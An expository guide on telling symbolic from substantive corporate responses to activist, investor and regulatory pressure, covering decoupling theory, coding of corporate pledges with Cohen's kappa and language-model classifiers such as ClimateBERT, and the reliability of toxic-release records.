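# How to Tell Symbolic from Substantive Corporate Responses to Pressure

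## What makes a corporate response symbolic or substantive

When activists, investors or regulators press a company to behave differently, it usually responds with a policy, a target, a new committee or a promise with a date. Sometimes its conduct changes too. Management researchers call a response *symbolic* when it changes what the company says or displays but leaves its operations much as they were. A *substantive* response changes operations in the direction demanded and requires the company to commit money, staff or time, or to give up some freedom to act. Researchers have developed ways to tell the two apart for pollution, working conditions and executive pay. The same distinction applies to the safety promises that companies training the most capable AI models now make.

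In 2010, critics attacked Nestlé over deforestation and peatland fires in Indonesia, where it was buying palm oil. Nestlé replied on its Facebook page that it shared the concern and had committed to using certified sustainable palm oil by 2015, when it expected enough to be on sale. *Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) reports that critics saw the reply as more hypocrisy. They may have been right, but the reply alone can't show that, because a company that intended to change its buying could have posted the same words as one that intended to wait until the critics lost interest.

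The attack on Nestlé is an example of *pressure*, a demand on a company backed by a threat to its reputation, income or freedom to act. The Facebook post is a *claim*, a public statement about what the company values, does or will do. To find out whether the company acted on it, an outsider has to turn to the *operational record*, the data that a company's activity produces or that others produce by observing it. For palm oil, that would include purchase contracts, shipment certificates and satellite images of the plantations. Each of these is an *indicator* of change, an observable quantity that stands for something nobody can observe directly.

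Some indicators are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose Nestlé had appointed a head of sustainable sourcing. A company that was changing its buying would probably do that, but so would one that only wanted to deflect criticism, so the appointment should barely change an analyst's opinion. Suppose instead that it had cancelled contracts with its cheapest suppliers and paid more for oil from others. A company that only wanted to deflect criticism has little reason to do this. A *diagnostic indicator* is one that is much more likely to appear if the response is substantive than if it is symbolic. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of these two likelihoods, so an indicator that is uncommon even among companies that really change can still be strong evidence if it is far rarer among those that do not.

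Companies have an economic reason to imitate substantive action with symbolic action, since they can get part of the benefit for less money upfront. *Demand-driven CSR* (2026), a Stockholm School of Economics research brief on corporate social responsibility (companies' voluntary social and environmental efforts), reports that firms taking either kind of action get better long-term credit ratings than firms that do nothing. Substantive action earns the stronger ratings but costs more at the start.

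### Two kinds of decoupling

The idea that an organisation's daily work can differ from how it officially presents itself is older than the research on corporate promises. Researchers who studied organisations up close kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody implemented and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. These findings conflicted with the prevailing theory, which held that organisations have charts of offices, policies and procedures because these are the best way to coordinate complicated work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why all organisations build formal structures if those structures do not steer the work.

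Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt some structures to gain legitimacy. People come to believe that a proper organisation has certain parts, such as a personnel department or a research unit, and an organisation with those parts gains trust, resources and a better chance of survival whether or not the parts do any good. Safety and pollution are among their examples. Once these issues have their own laws and professions, organisations set up matching programmes.

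Such parts often interfere with the work or with each other. Meyer and Rowan consider four ways out: an organisation can defy the outside demands, cut itself off from the outside world, admit cynically that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform. None of them works well. Promising reform, for instance, makes the organisation look illegitimate as it is now. Organisations instead turn to *decoupling*, a lasting separation between stated policy and daily practice. They keep goals vague (in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). They also delegate the work to professionals without looking too closely, and turn inspection into a ceremony.

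Missing data is part of how decoupling works. Meyer and Rowan describe hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement, because close monitoring would only expose the inconsistency between policy and practice. So when a company has no figures on what it promised to improve, their absence is evidence of decoupling. The evidence is weak because Meyer and Rowan do not think decoupling requires fraud. In their account, the people involved mostly act in good faith and work hard to keep things running in practice.

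They also expected decoupling to be more common where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect each car that a manufacturer sells, but nobody can do the same for a high-school graduate. Organisations sometimes make their product harder to judge by redefining it in vaguer terms, which reduces anyone's right to inspect it.

In this account the typical failure is a policy that nobody carries out, which Bromley and Powell (2012) call policy-practice decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, they argued that a newer failure, *means-ends decoupling*, had become more common and did more damage. In this newer pattern, an organisation carries out a policy, but the policy does not produce the result it was adopted for. Demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to carry out their policies, and many now do. Where the link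 between means and ends is opaque, Bromley and Powell expect three problems: internal structures grow more complex as the organisation tries to monitor itself, reform never ends, and the organisation diverts resources from its core goals.

This could happen in palm oil without anyone cheating. Nestlé could buy only certified oil while plantations on cleared peatland sold theirs to other buyers, and the forest would keep shrinking at the same rate. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* examines this kind of voluntary sustainability standard, in fields where practices, causes and performance are hard to chart, and describes a trade-off between complying with a standard and achieving its goals. One reason may be that, as Meyer and Rowan remark, general rules often suit particular situations badly. A uniform rule is easy to audit but more likely to be wrong for a given farm. An audit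 that finds full compliance therefore rules out policy-practice decoupling but gives little evidence about whether the practice achieves its goal.

### Intent, effort and results

Definitions of "symbolic" and "substantive" have always varied. Mahon and Waddock's 1992 definition, which Hudson's *Symbolic responses* reproduces from a later paper, contrasts attempts to frame an issue with definite actions to deal with it, which often require money, equipment or staff. *Willing and Able* (Durand, Hawn and Ioannou, 2017) defines the terms more strictly. It defines symbolic responses as promises of changes that managers have not made and may never make, together with nominal acts that give an impression of something larger. It defines substantive responses as significant changes that carry material costs and that the company cannot easily reverse, such as selling a division.

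*Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a systematic review of environmental management articles published in July 2026, sorts the literature's criteria into three frames:

- **Intent**: the company's underlying motives for acting.
- **Effort**: the depth of the changes in its operations.
- **Results**: whether its environmental performance improved.

The review concerns climate pledges, but the three frames apply to any demand on a company. Bowen's *Study 1*, a book chapter on symbolic gaps in environmental strategy, had already separated measures of stated intent, implementation and actual reduction in harm. Many disagreements over whether a company has "really" changed are probably about which of the three to use.

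In easy cases, the criteria give the same result. A company that wants to cut pollution, rebuilds its plants and pollutes less meets every criterion for a substantive response. The table applies the criteria to five harder cases.

| Case | Intent | Effort | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real spending, no improvement | Substantive, if the company meant it | Substantive | Symbolic |
| Improvement caused by a recession | No verdict | Symbolic | Substantive |
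| Full delivery from a cynical motive | Symbolic | Substantive | Substantive |
| Token change | Probably symbolic | Depends on whether the analyst checks its size | Symbolic |
| Sincere pledge, not yet due | Substantive | Depends on preparations so far | No verdict yet |

A clothing company that spends heavily on factory inspections may find after three years that conditions are no better. This is means-ends decoupling, and the Results criterion puts the company in the same class as a competitor that issued a press release and did nothing else. That is fair if the question is whether the workers gained anything, but it seems wrong if the question is whether the company responded. The two questions need separate answers, because a single label of "symbolic" doesn't show whether the company failed to act or acted without helping workers. The company stops deserving credit for effort, though,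 once it knows that the inspections achieve nothing and continues them because they look good. The inspections have then become the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described.

A recession produces the reverse problem. Suppose a steelmaker promises to cut emissions, then demand collapses, half its furnaces stand idle and emissions fall by 40 percent. Emissions would have fallen just as far in the *counterfactual*, where nobody pressed the company, yet judged by Results alone it has kept its word. Measuring emissions per tonne of steel partly corrects for the lower output. Effort, measured by capital spending, is a better test than Results here, because a company that has not invested in cleaner furnaces will pollute as before when orders return.

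A company can make substantive changes for cynical reasons, which is a problem only for a test based on motives. People living next to a chemical plant, for example, do not much mind whether it installed filters out of conviction or to win a contract. In Durand and colleagues' model, managers weigh how much an issue resonates with them and gets priority (its salience) separately from the perceived costs and benefits of acting. Firms whose managers care a lot may therefore respond symbolically if the costs seem to exceed the benefits, while firms whose managers care little may act substantively if it seems profitable. The model is theoretical and does not measure how often either happens, but the Stockholm brief is consistent with it, reporting that firms are more likely to take substantive action when investors or government bodies monitor them closely, or after a severe and visible disaster.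 If so, much genuine change starts with outside pressure, and a test that required pure motives would exclude it.

### Token change

The Effort criterion also has a weakness, which James Westphal of the University of Michigan has done the most to expose. A *token change* is a real alteration that is too small to affect anything. The standard example is a bonus criterion. Suppose a chief executive can earn a bonus of $2 million, and the board adds a climate target with a weight of 2 percent. The company can now truthfully announce that its chief executive's pay depends on the climate, but only $40,000 is at stake. If a decision that raises emissions also raises the profit-based part of the bonus by $200,000, the plan still rewards the executive for making it.

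*Systemic Symbolic Management, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Corporate Purpose* (Westphal, 2023) finds that, with rare exceptions, social and environmental performance has only a token presence in American executives' incentive plans. Westphal makes the same point in a recorded talk on the paper, *The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility*. He says researchers missed this partly because they took the presence of such criteria as proof that there was no decoupling. The pattern extends one that Westphal and Edward Zajac documented in executives' long-term incentive plans in the 1990s.

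Board committees can also be symbolic, in a way that pay tables don't show. A growing number of boards have a sustainability committee, which outsiders often count as a sign of good governance. Westphal reports from surveys and interviews that directors do not normally expect the committee's concerns to enter the full board's strategic decisions. If other directors discuss the social or environmental side of a decision at all, they tend to do so afterwards, while preparing what to tell the public. The committee may meet and write good reports, but its concerns come up too late to change the decision.

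Westphal finds a similar inversion in the advice companies buy. The pay consultancy WTW, where he used to work, sells a "funnel" that starts with the climate topics that matter most to the board, narrows them to those the company discloses, and chooses the pay measures from what is left. Executive incentives then follow from the company's climate policy, although the advertising presents them as driving it.

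Evidence about weak bonus criteria is not enough on its own to support Westphal's broader conclusion that decoupling is now an entrenched part of corporate governance. A weight of 2 percent might later rise to 20 percent, and researchers would have to check again after a few years to find out. It is hard to dispute the narrower point that anyone measuring effort has to ask how large a change is relative to the other factors in the decision, and whether it comes early enough to affect the outcome. A checklist that records only whether a company has a committee, a policy or a target will count token changes as real ones.

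### The pledge that is not yet due

A sincere promise for a distant date is the hardest of the five cases. Many companies have pledged net zero emissions by around the middle of the century, a date that became common after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2018 report on 1.5°C. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) have data on such long-term targets for 1,972 companies. Under the strict Results criterion, nobody could judge these pledges for decades. Under Durand and colleagues' definition, they are symbolic from the day they are announced, because managers have promised a change they have not yet made.

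Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, think this treats talk unfairly. They use *aspirational talk* to mean a company's descriptions of itself that its practices do not yet live up to, and they deny that this gap is necessarily bad. Their argument starts from speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how people do things by speaking. Making a promise is itself an action, because it gives other people grounds for complaint if the promise is broken. Similarly, a company that announces an ambition gives its staff, customers and critics a standard to hold it to, and competitors may feel obliged to match that ambition. One executive recognised this effect, calling public statements a "commitment device" in Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US, as summarised by Emerald Publishing.

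Idealised language seems to have changed what companies do in some cases. Christensen and colleagues cite research by Livesey and Graham, who found that Shell's idealised language about sustainable development drew the company into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to revise some of its practices. If outsiders had insisted that companies speak only of what they already do, change could not have come about this way, and companies would have had a strong reason to set low goals.

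Talk can replace action as well as start it. The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson holds that talk in one direction compensates for action in the opposite one. When a company sets up a council for gender equality, for example, everyone feels reassured that somebody is dealing with the matter, and the pressure to do more goes away. Chocolate manufacturers including Hershey, Mars and Nestlé have declared their support for ending child slavery, but child labour has remained the basis of cheap cocoa production in West Africa. Christensen and colleagues raise this example themselves and concede that a company can spend its whole life "becoming" without ever "arriving". According to *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), managers who keep up self-persuasive rhetoric that contradicts the company's current business also create tensions among staff that end in disengagement.

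Both sides describe real possibilities, and a few case studies cannot show which is more common. But the defenders of aspirational talk say it works on the condition that audiences both take the ambition seriously and demand action. A pledge by itself is therefore poor evidence that a company will change, but it matters because other people can use it to press for change.

The wording of a company's commitment also matters. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) contrasts a company that promises to be carbon neutral by 2030 with one that calls sustainability an integral part of its values. The second statement has no deadline, so nobody can show that the company missed it.

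When a pledge has a date, an analyst can look for the steps a company would need to take before then to meet it, such as setting intermediate targets, committing a budget, and making changes to plants that take fifteen years to pay for themselves. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* finds that many companies still lack credible plans for reaching their climate targets and that there is little evidence of structural change in business models.

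### Whether to drop intent

Several of these cases would be simpler if motives did not count at all. The argument for leaving them out goes like this:

1. A criterion is useful for sorting responses only if an outsider can tell whether a response meets it.
2. Outsiders can see a company's claims and its operational record. They cannot see its managers' motives.
3. Claims do not reveal motives, because sincere and insincere companies have the same reasons to make them.
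4. The operational record does not reveal motives either, because the same gap between policy and practice can come from deceit or from muddle.
5. What people who press a company want is changed operations, and effort and results already cover that.
6. Therefore analysts should sort responses by effort and results, and drop intent.

Christensen and colleagues accept something close to the second premise. They set sincerity aside because a spokesperson's state of mind is hard to establish and, strictly speaking, irrelevant to whether a statement succeeds. The fourth premise has good empirical support. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units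 responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without intent. In such a firm, it is unclear whose intent an analyst should look for.

The second premise is too strong. Interviews, leaked memos and court-ordered disclosures can provide some evidence of motives, and Crilly and colleagues could not have told faking from muddling without their interviews. But such evidence is expensive to collect and rarely exists for every company in a comparison, so the premise holds well enough for routine use.

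Critics of the argument have a stronger case against the fifth premise. People who press a company want the changes in its operations to last, and intent may predict whether they will. Suppose two retailers both raise wages in their suppliers' factories after a boycott. The managers of the first have come to think the old wages were wrong, while the managers of the second want the boycott to end. Their records are identical for the first two years. When the campaigners then move on to another industry, only the first retailer keeps paying the higher wages.

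There is some evidence for this link. Hyatt and Berente's *Substantive or Symbolic Environmental Strategies?* (2017) found that the main driver of substantive environmental commitments is pressure from people inside the company who act on what they think is right. However, this finding concerns which companies commit, and does not cover what they do after outside pressure stops. The retreat of financial firms from net zero alliances, described in ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers*, is closer to the situation the objection describes. Even there, a firm that leaves an alliance may keep its policies, so departures alone do not show which firms changed their conduct.

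Defenders of the argument can reply that persistence can be measured directly. If intent matters because it predicts who will still be paying in year five, an analyst can look at the payroll in year five. Some of the answer is available on the first day. Durand and colleagues require that a substantive change be hard to reverse, and an analyst can check this in contracts and accounts. A retailer that signs ten-year wage agreements is bound by them whatever its managers feel, but it can stop paying a discretionary bonus.

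This reply is right, but it doesn't help a regulator who must decide today whether to accept a voluntary promise in place of a law and cannot wait until year five. Some worthwhile changes are also easy to undo. The regulator therefore has to guess at the company's motives. Statements of sincerity should count for almost nothing in that guess. It should rest on the company's record: how it behaved the last time attention faded, whether it took costly steps before anyone demanded them, and whether it kept going where nobody was looking.

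### A working definition

It makes sense to assess a company's effort first, its results after a lag, and its intent only by inference. A response is substantive if the company has changed its operations in the direction demanded, at a cost that is more than token relative to the other factors driving its decisions. It is symbolic if the company has changed its claims or displays but not its operations. Even a sincere pledge is symbolic if the company has not yet acted on it, though the company can change that assessment by starting work.

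Results serve as a check on the classification. The analyst should decide in advance how long to wait for them, based on how long the change ought to take, and should compare the outcome with an estimate of what would have happened without the response, so that a company doesn't get credit for the effects of a recession. Effort that has produced no results by then should be classed as means-ends decoupling, separately from empty promises. The analyst may infer intent from a long enough record but should never record it as an observation.

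By these criteria, an observer in 2010 would have called Nestlé's palm oil promise symbolic so far. By 2012 there should have been contracts to inspect, and prices showing whether the company was paying extra for certified oil. The promise fell due in 2015, when the share of certified oil in Nestlé's purchases could be checked. Whether less peatland burned as a result is a separate and harder question, because it depends on who bought the oil that Nestlé turned down.

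## Coding what companies say

A researcher comparing two hundred companies has to read thousands of statements like Nestlé's palm oil promise, and do so in a way that others can repeat. The standard method is *content analysis*, in which people or software sort texts into categories by written rules and then count the texts in each category.

### From documents to codes

The researcher first chooses which documents to read. Press releases show what a company wanted to publicise and on which day. Annual reports take much the same form every year, which makes companies easier to compare, but a report published in March contains little about how the company reacted to a protest the previous May. Web pages are often the most current source and the easiest for a company to change without telling anyone.

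Mixing document types makes companies hard to compare. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, studied 828 US-listed companies, using sustainability reports where they existed and annual reports or other official documents where they did not. Sustainability reports are written to discuss sustainability commitments, so a company with one will probably seem more committed than a company judged by its annual report, even if their policies are identical.

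The researcher next chooses the unit, the piece of text that receives one code. If the unit is a whole press release, a release with three promises counts once. If it is a paragraph, the researcher needs a rule for combining the paragraphs' codes. Hassani and colleagues label a report as "commitment" if more than 40 percent of its climate paragraphs state one. A company can therefore lose the label by adding several pages on flood risk, even if it withdraws no promises.

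The *codebook* defines each category, with examples and rulings on awkward cases. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025) re-examined 29 collections of labelled climate texts. They found that one collection, which marks whether a paragraph contains a commitment or action, had no clear instruction on how to label company values, governance structures or existing processes. This gap matters for studying symbolic responses because companies can create governance structures, such as a new committee, to appear active.

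Two people then code the same sample separately, and the researcher measures how often they agree before they discuss it, because coders who talk first will agree more. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a paper on flawed tests of AI models, registered its decision rules before coding began and saved the agreement scores before someone who had done none of the coding settled the disputes.

### Cohen's kappa

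Raw agreement flatters coders, because two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two coders read 100 press releases and decide whether each one makes a social or environmental claim:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 40 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 releases, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each coder says yes half the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to a quarter of the releases and both would say no to another quarter, which gives a chance agreement of 0.5. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

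kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

When one answer is rare, kappa can be low even though the coders usually agree. Suppose both coders say yes to 2 releases, both say no to 90, and they disagree on the other 8, with each saying yes to 4. They agree on 92 percent of releases, but each says no 94 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.887 and kappa is only 0.29. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), which tests software coders against people, one theme had agreement of 0.93 and a kappa of 0.20.

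*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) relays a proposal to use Gwet's AC1 in such cases, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. For the 92 percent example, AC1 is 0.91. That seems too generous, because the coders agreed on only 2 of the 10 releases to which at least one of them said yes. If the study is about the rare claims, kappa's low value is a fair warning. It is best to report both coefficients with the table of counts.

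### Boycotts and press releases

McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, used the method to test whether companies talk more about their good works after activists boycott them. Research assistants searched six national US newspapers from 1990 to 2005 for the word "boycott" and found 195 boycotts of publicly traded companies, with 237 targets in all. Excluding targets that lacked financial data or that another company had bought that year left 221 cases.

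The study counted *prosocial claims*, press releases in which a company associates itself with a voluntary social benefit, such as disaster relief, environmental protection, education or the arts. The search covered the two largest press release services for the six months before and the six months after each boycott. The study excluded releases the company had not sent itself. It also excluded announcements of awards, because a company does not control when it wins one. This left 1,283 claims.

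Boycotted companies made an average of 2.42 claims in the six months before the boycott and 3.37 in the six months after. Among similar companies that were not boycotted, the average fell slightly. The estimated difference in the main model is 0.455 on a logarithmic scale, so the boycotted companies' rate of claims was about 58 percent higher than it would have been if they had followed the comparison group.

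A company might have been issuing more press releases about everything, so McDonnell and King controlled for the number of other releases. To explain why some boycotted companies responded more than others, they also took account of size, profitability, industry, the issue in dispute, the date and whether the target was a subsidiary. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12 percent higher rate of claims. Among companies outside *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired firms, those that had made no claims before a boycott had less than a 1 percent chance of making four or more after it, while those that had made ten had a nearly 70 percent chance. Companies with press offices practised in making such claims seem to use them when boycotted.

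McDonnell and King counted announcements but did not check them against any operational record, so their results don't show whether the companies changed their operations. No press release issued after a boycott mentioned the dispute. A company accused of mistreating workers might have announced the same gift to a museum whether or not it had raised wages.

The companies may not even have done more good works of other kinds. Their press releases after a boycott were not longer than those before it, and were not more likely to involve a donation or a larger sum. There were more releases, so total giving may have gone up if each described a gift of the usual size. Or the companies may have publicised gifts that they would otherwise have made quietly. An earlier draft by McDonnell and King, with a smaller sample, called this kind of press release a "corporate social action". The published article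 more accurately calls it a claim.

### Grading a pledge

Counting treats every claim alike, but some claims are much easier to hold a company to than others. A coder can grade a pledge by asking whether it names five things:

- a **target**, meaning a result that the company will either reach or miss
- a **baseline** from which to measure the change
- a **date**
- a **budget**
- a **means of checking**, such as an outside audit or published data

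The table grades three pledges. The vague and precise ones are invented. The middle one comes from a plan by the bank TD, which Calamai and colleagues quote as an example of text that is hard to label. The vague pledge reads: "We are committed to leading our industry towards a cleaner future." The precise one reads: "By 2030 we will cut emissions from our plants by 40 percent from their 2024 level. We will spend $300 million on new furnaces and publish audited figures every year."

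| | Vague pledge | TD's pledge | Precise pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | No | Yes, net zero emissions | Yes, a 40 percent cut |
| Baseline | No | Not needed for zero | Yes, 2024 |
| Date | No | Yes, 2050 | Yes, 2030 |
| Budget | No | No | Yes, $300 million |
| Means of checking | No | No | Yes, audited figures |

The coder should ignore TD's description of its plan as "bold and ambitious". The grade covers only the two sentences that Calamai and colleagues quote. The full plan may well contain a budget, and a coder grading the whole document would look for one.

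Reporting the five answers separately is better than adding them into a score. A pledge that lacked only a date would score four out of five, even though the company would have no deadline to miss. A pledge can also score high and require no change from the company. If the steelmaker had already scheduled the closure of its two oldest plants, the 40 percent cut might have happened without the pledge. Precision makes a broken promise easier to detect, so a company that expects to break its promise has some reason to be vague. The same five questions work for promises about AI safety.

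### ClimateBERT and the cheap talk index

Large companies publish far more than a few coders can read and grade by hand. In *ClimateBert*, Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021) built a language model for this task by further training a small general-purpose model on 2,046,523 paragraphs about climate, roughly half from news articles and the rest from research abstracts and company reports. During this training the model learns to predict missing words, so nobody has to label the text.

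The second stage uses human labels to teach the model to recognise climate-related paragraphs. At least four experts labelled each of 1,220 paragraphs from company reports, and the researchers discussed the borderline cases. The usual measure of success is the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged paragraphs that belong in a category with the share of that category's paragraphs that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. The best version of ClimateBERT scored 0.991 on this task. The general model, which was not trained on the two million climate paragraphs, scored 0.986, so the extra training helped only a little.

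It is easy to tell whether a paragraph is about climate, but harder to judge whether it contains a commitment or whether it is specific, meaning that it gives clear, tangible details about that particular company. For specificity, the *Dataset Card for climate_specificity* lists 1,000 expert-labelled paragraphs for training and 320 for testing. ClimateBERT's reported F1 scores are 0.81 for commitments and 0.77 for specificity. Calamai and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same data, and a program that used only word frequencies scored about 0.73 and 0.72. Their scoring formula differed slightly, but the gap is small enough to suggest that much of the task depends on vocabulary.

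Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used these classifiers to build a *cheap talk index*:

cheap talk index = non-specific commitments / all commitments

A report with 40 paragraphs that contain commitments, 26 of them non-specific, scores 0.65 on the index. In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues describe applying the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World share index. Companies that the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ had targeted for pressure scored about 0.04 to 0.06 lower. Companies that publicly supported the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a voluntary reporting scheme, scored somewhat higher. Bad environmental news was also associated with more cheap talk, which fits what McDonnell and King found for boycotts.

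Oddly, companies that had announced a target checked by the Science Based Targets initiative scored no better on the index than other companies, even though such a target is about as specific as a climate commitment gets. One explanation is that the index averages over every paragraph, and the target takes up only one. The index measures how a company usually writes about its commitments, which may differ from how firm its most important commitment is.

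According to the slides, "cheap talkers" increase their emissions more. This holds for 2017 to 2020, most clearly for total emissions, but there was no significant relationship over the whole period from 2010.

Classification errors may obscure some of the differences between companies. Suppose the classifier mislabels 20 percent of specific commitments and 20 percent of nonspecific ones. A company whose true index is 0.2 would appear to score 0.32, and a company at 0.8 would appear to score 0.68, shrinking the difference from 0.6 to 0.36. Random errors of this kind make real relationships look weaker. Errors that are more common in some industries than in others could make relationships appear where none exist.

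Hassani and colleagues used the same classifiers on their 828 companies. Reports with more discussion of climate risk tended to contain more explicit commitments, but numerical targets had little connection with a report's tone. Companies of all sizes and in all sectors wrote in much the same style, which suggests that they copy one another and limits what their prose can reveal about any one company.

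### Language models as coders

General-purpose language models have made a separate classifier less necessary. A researcher can put the codebook and a few examples into a prompt and ask the model to code each text. The quality of the answers depends on the question, the prompt and the human labels used to check them.

Coders need a question they can answer from the text. In *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), researchers asked several open models whether social media adverts were greenwashing, which the prompt defined as making false or misleading statements about climate impact. Three research assistants answered the same question for 1,000 random adverts, with up to five minutes for each so that they could look up information. The models labelled adverts as greenwashing far more often than the assistants did. This is unsurprising, since nobody can tell from an advert alone whether it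 is false. "Does this advert name a date?" would have been a fairer question for both.

In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, asking a model to reason step by step without first giving it proper coding instructions lowered its agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.63. Coding each text ten times raised kappa for the rare theme mentioned earlier from 0.20 to 0.49. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* warns that agreement achieved with a carefully built prompt may not carry over to looser everyday use. A published accuracy figure therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and codebook that was tested, and a researcher who changes any of them has to test again.

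*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study from outside corporate research, offers a good validation procedure. The study labelled 17,930 turns of conversation. Two people first coded a sample, which gave both an answer key and a measure of how far people agree with each other. Four models then coded the remaining items in the sample without seeing the answers. Before looking at any scores, the researchers decided to use a model for a field only if its agreement with the key came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two people. A mid-priced model met this standard on ten of the twelve fields, and a more capable one met it on the other two. Both models then labelled everything so that the researchers could check whether their findings depended on the choice of model.

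The rule sets a low standard when the two people often disagree. A study of corporate pledges should also set a minimum for human agreement, and drop or rewrite any category where agreement falls below it.

As models improve, the labels used to test them become the weak point. Calamai and colleagues examined 503 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model by 2025 standards, disagreed with the official label. The model was plainly wrong in 45 percent of them, while the label was wrong in 17 percent and debatable in the remaining 39 percent. These shares are rough, because two of the researchers sorting a subset of the cases agreed with a kappa of only 0.395. Still, a model that matched every label in such a collection would reproduce many mistakes.

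*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers a way to test an answer key. Its three human coders were the researchers, who were not experts in every subject they coded, so they treated the original expert's label as a fourth opinion and tested whether it differed from their labels more than their labels differed from each other. They found no evidence that it did in any of the three studies they checked.

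### Volume, deleted pages and silence

Even perfectly accurate coding can mislead. A company that hires a bigger press office might go from 50 releases a year, 5 of them about good works, to 100 releases, 10 of them about good works. Its claims about good works would double while remaining a tenth of its releases. McDonnell and King account for this by controlling for the number of other releases, which hardly changed in their sample.

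Using shares instead of counts solves that problem, but it lets exact commitments on side issues offset vague ones on the main issue. Suppose a chemical company makes 10 vague commitments about its plants and 30 exact ones about recycling in its offices. Its cheap talk index is only 0.25. A company that knew about the index could lower its score this way on purpose, and Bingler and colleagues cite research by Cao and others showing that companies adjust their wording to the software that reads their reports. Coders can guard against this by first marking whether each commitment concerns what the company is under pressure to change.

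Deleted pages bias the record in the company's favour. If a company abandons a pledge and removes it from its website, a researcher who looks later will find only the pledges that remain. Studies that use each company's latest report, as Hassani and colleagues do, have the same bias. The remedy is to save every page on the day of coding. For this reason, *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of 4,568 fact-checked claims, keeps Internet Archive copies of all the web pages it uses as evidence. Press release services also help because they keep copies that the company cannot quietly edit.

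Silence is the hardest to code, because the amount a company says has no fixed relation to what it does. A zero for a company that says nothing about its emissions records only its silence and is not evidence of inaction. Hassani and colleagues describe two long-standing theories, one that good performers disclose more because they have something to show, and the other that poor performers disclose more to repair their reputations. The evidence is mixed, and both may be true of the same company on different issues. Some companies also understate what they do, which Kim and Lyon, in a 2015 article on sustainability reporting, call "undue modesty".

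The codebook should have separate codes for a company that says it has acted, one that says it has not, and one that says nothing. Silence is evidence only when a company promised figures and then stopped publishing them. If a company never raised the subject, its statements don't show whether it has acted, and the researcher has to look at its operations.

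## Records of what companies do, and how far to trust them

How far to trust an operational record depends mostly on who produced it. A factory's pollution might appear in its annual report to a regulator, a hired auditor's file, an inspector's notes and a nearby sensor's readings. These records often disagree, and each producer has different reasons for getting the number wrong.

| Producer | What the record captures | What it misses | Who could bend it |
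|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Detail on many sites, year after year | Anything the company did not measure or the law does not list | The company, through its choice of estimates |
| An auditor the company pays | A specialist's view of a site | What happens between visits | An auditor who wants to be hired again |
| A public inspector | Violations at the sites inspectors visit | Sites they do not visit | An official who takes bribes or orders |
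| An instrument | What is physically in the air or water | Often, whose pollution it is | Whoever places, calibrates or interprets it |
| An administrative register, such as payroll tax or land title | Facts with legal or financial consequences | Anything officials have no reason to record | The company, by filing through subsidiaries |

### Toxic releases and Responsible Care

American researchers have relied heavily on the Toxics Release Inventory, a record that companies produce themselves. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports from manufacturing sites on how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used these reports to test whether a well-known industry promise had changed anything.

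The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

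King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because some are far more dangerous than others. A pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also adjusted for size, because members were larger than non-members. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a site with a given number of employees would normally release. A site's score was the difference between its actual releases and this estimate. The data covered 3,606 sites belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

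Members were dirtier than non-members of similar size in the same branch. From 1990 on they also improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record in other years, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that membership showed no sign of speeding up improvement.

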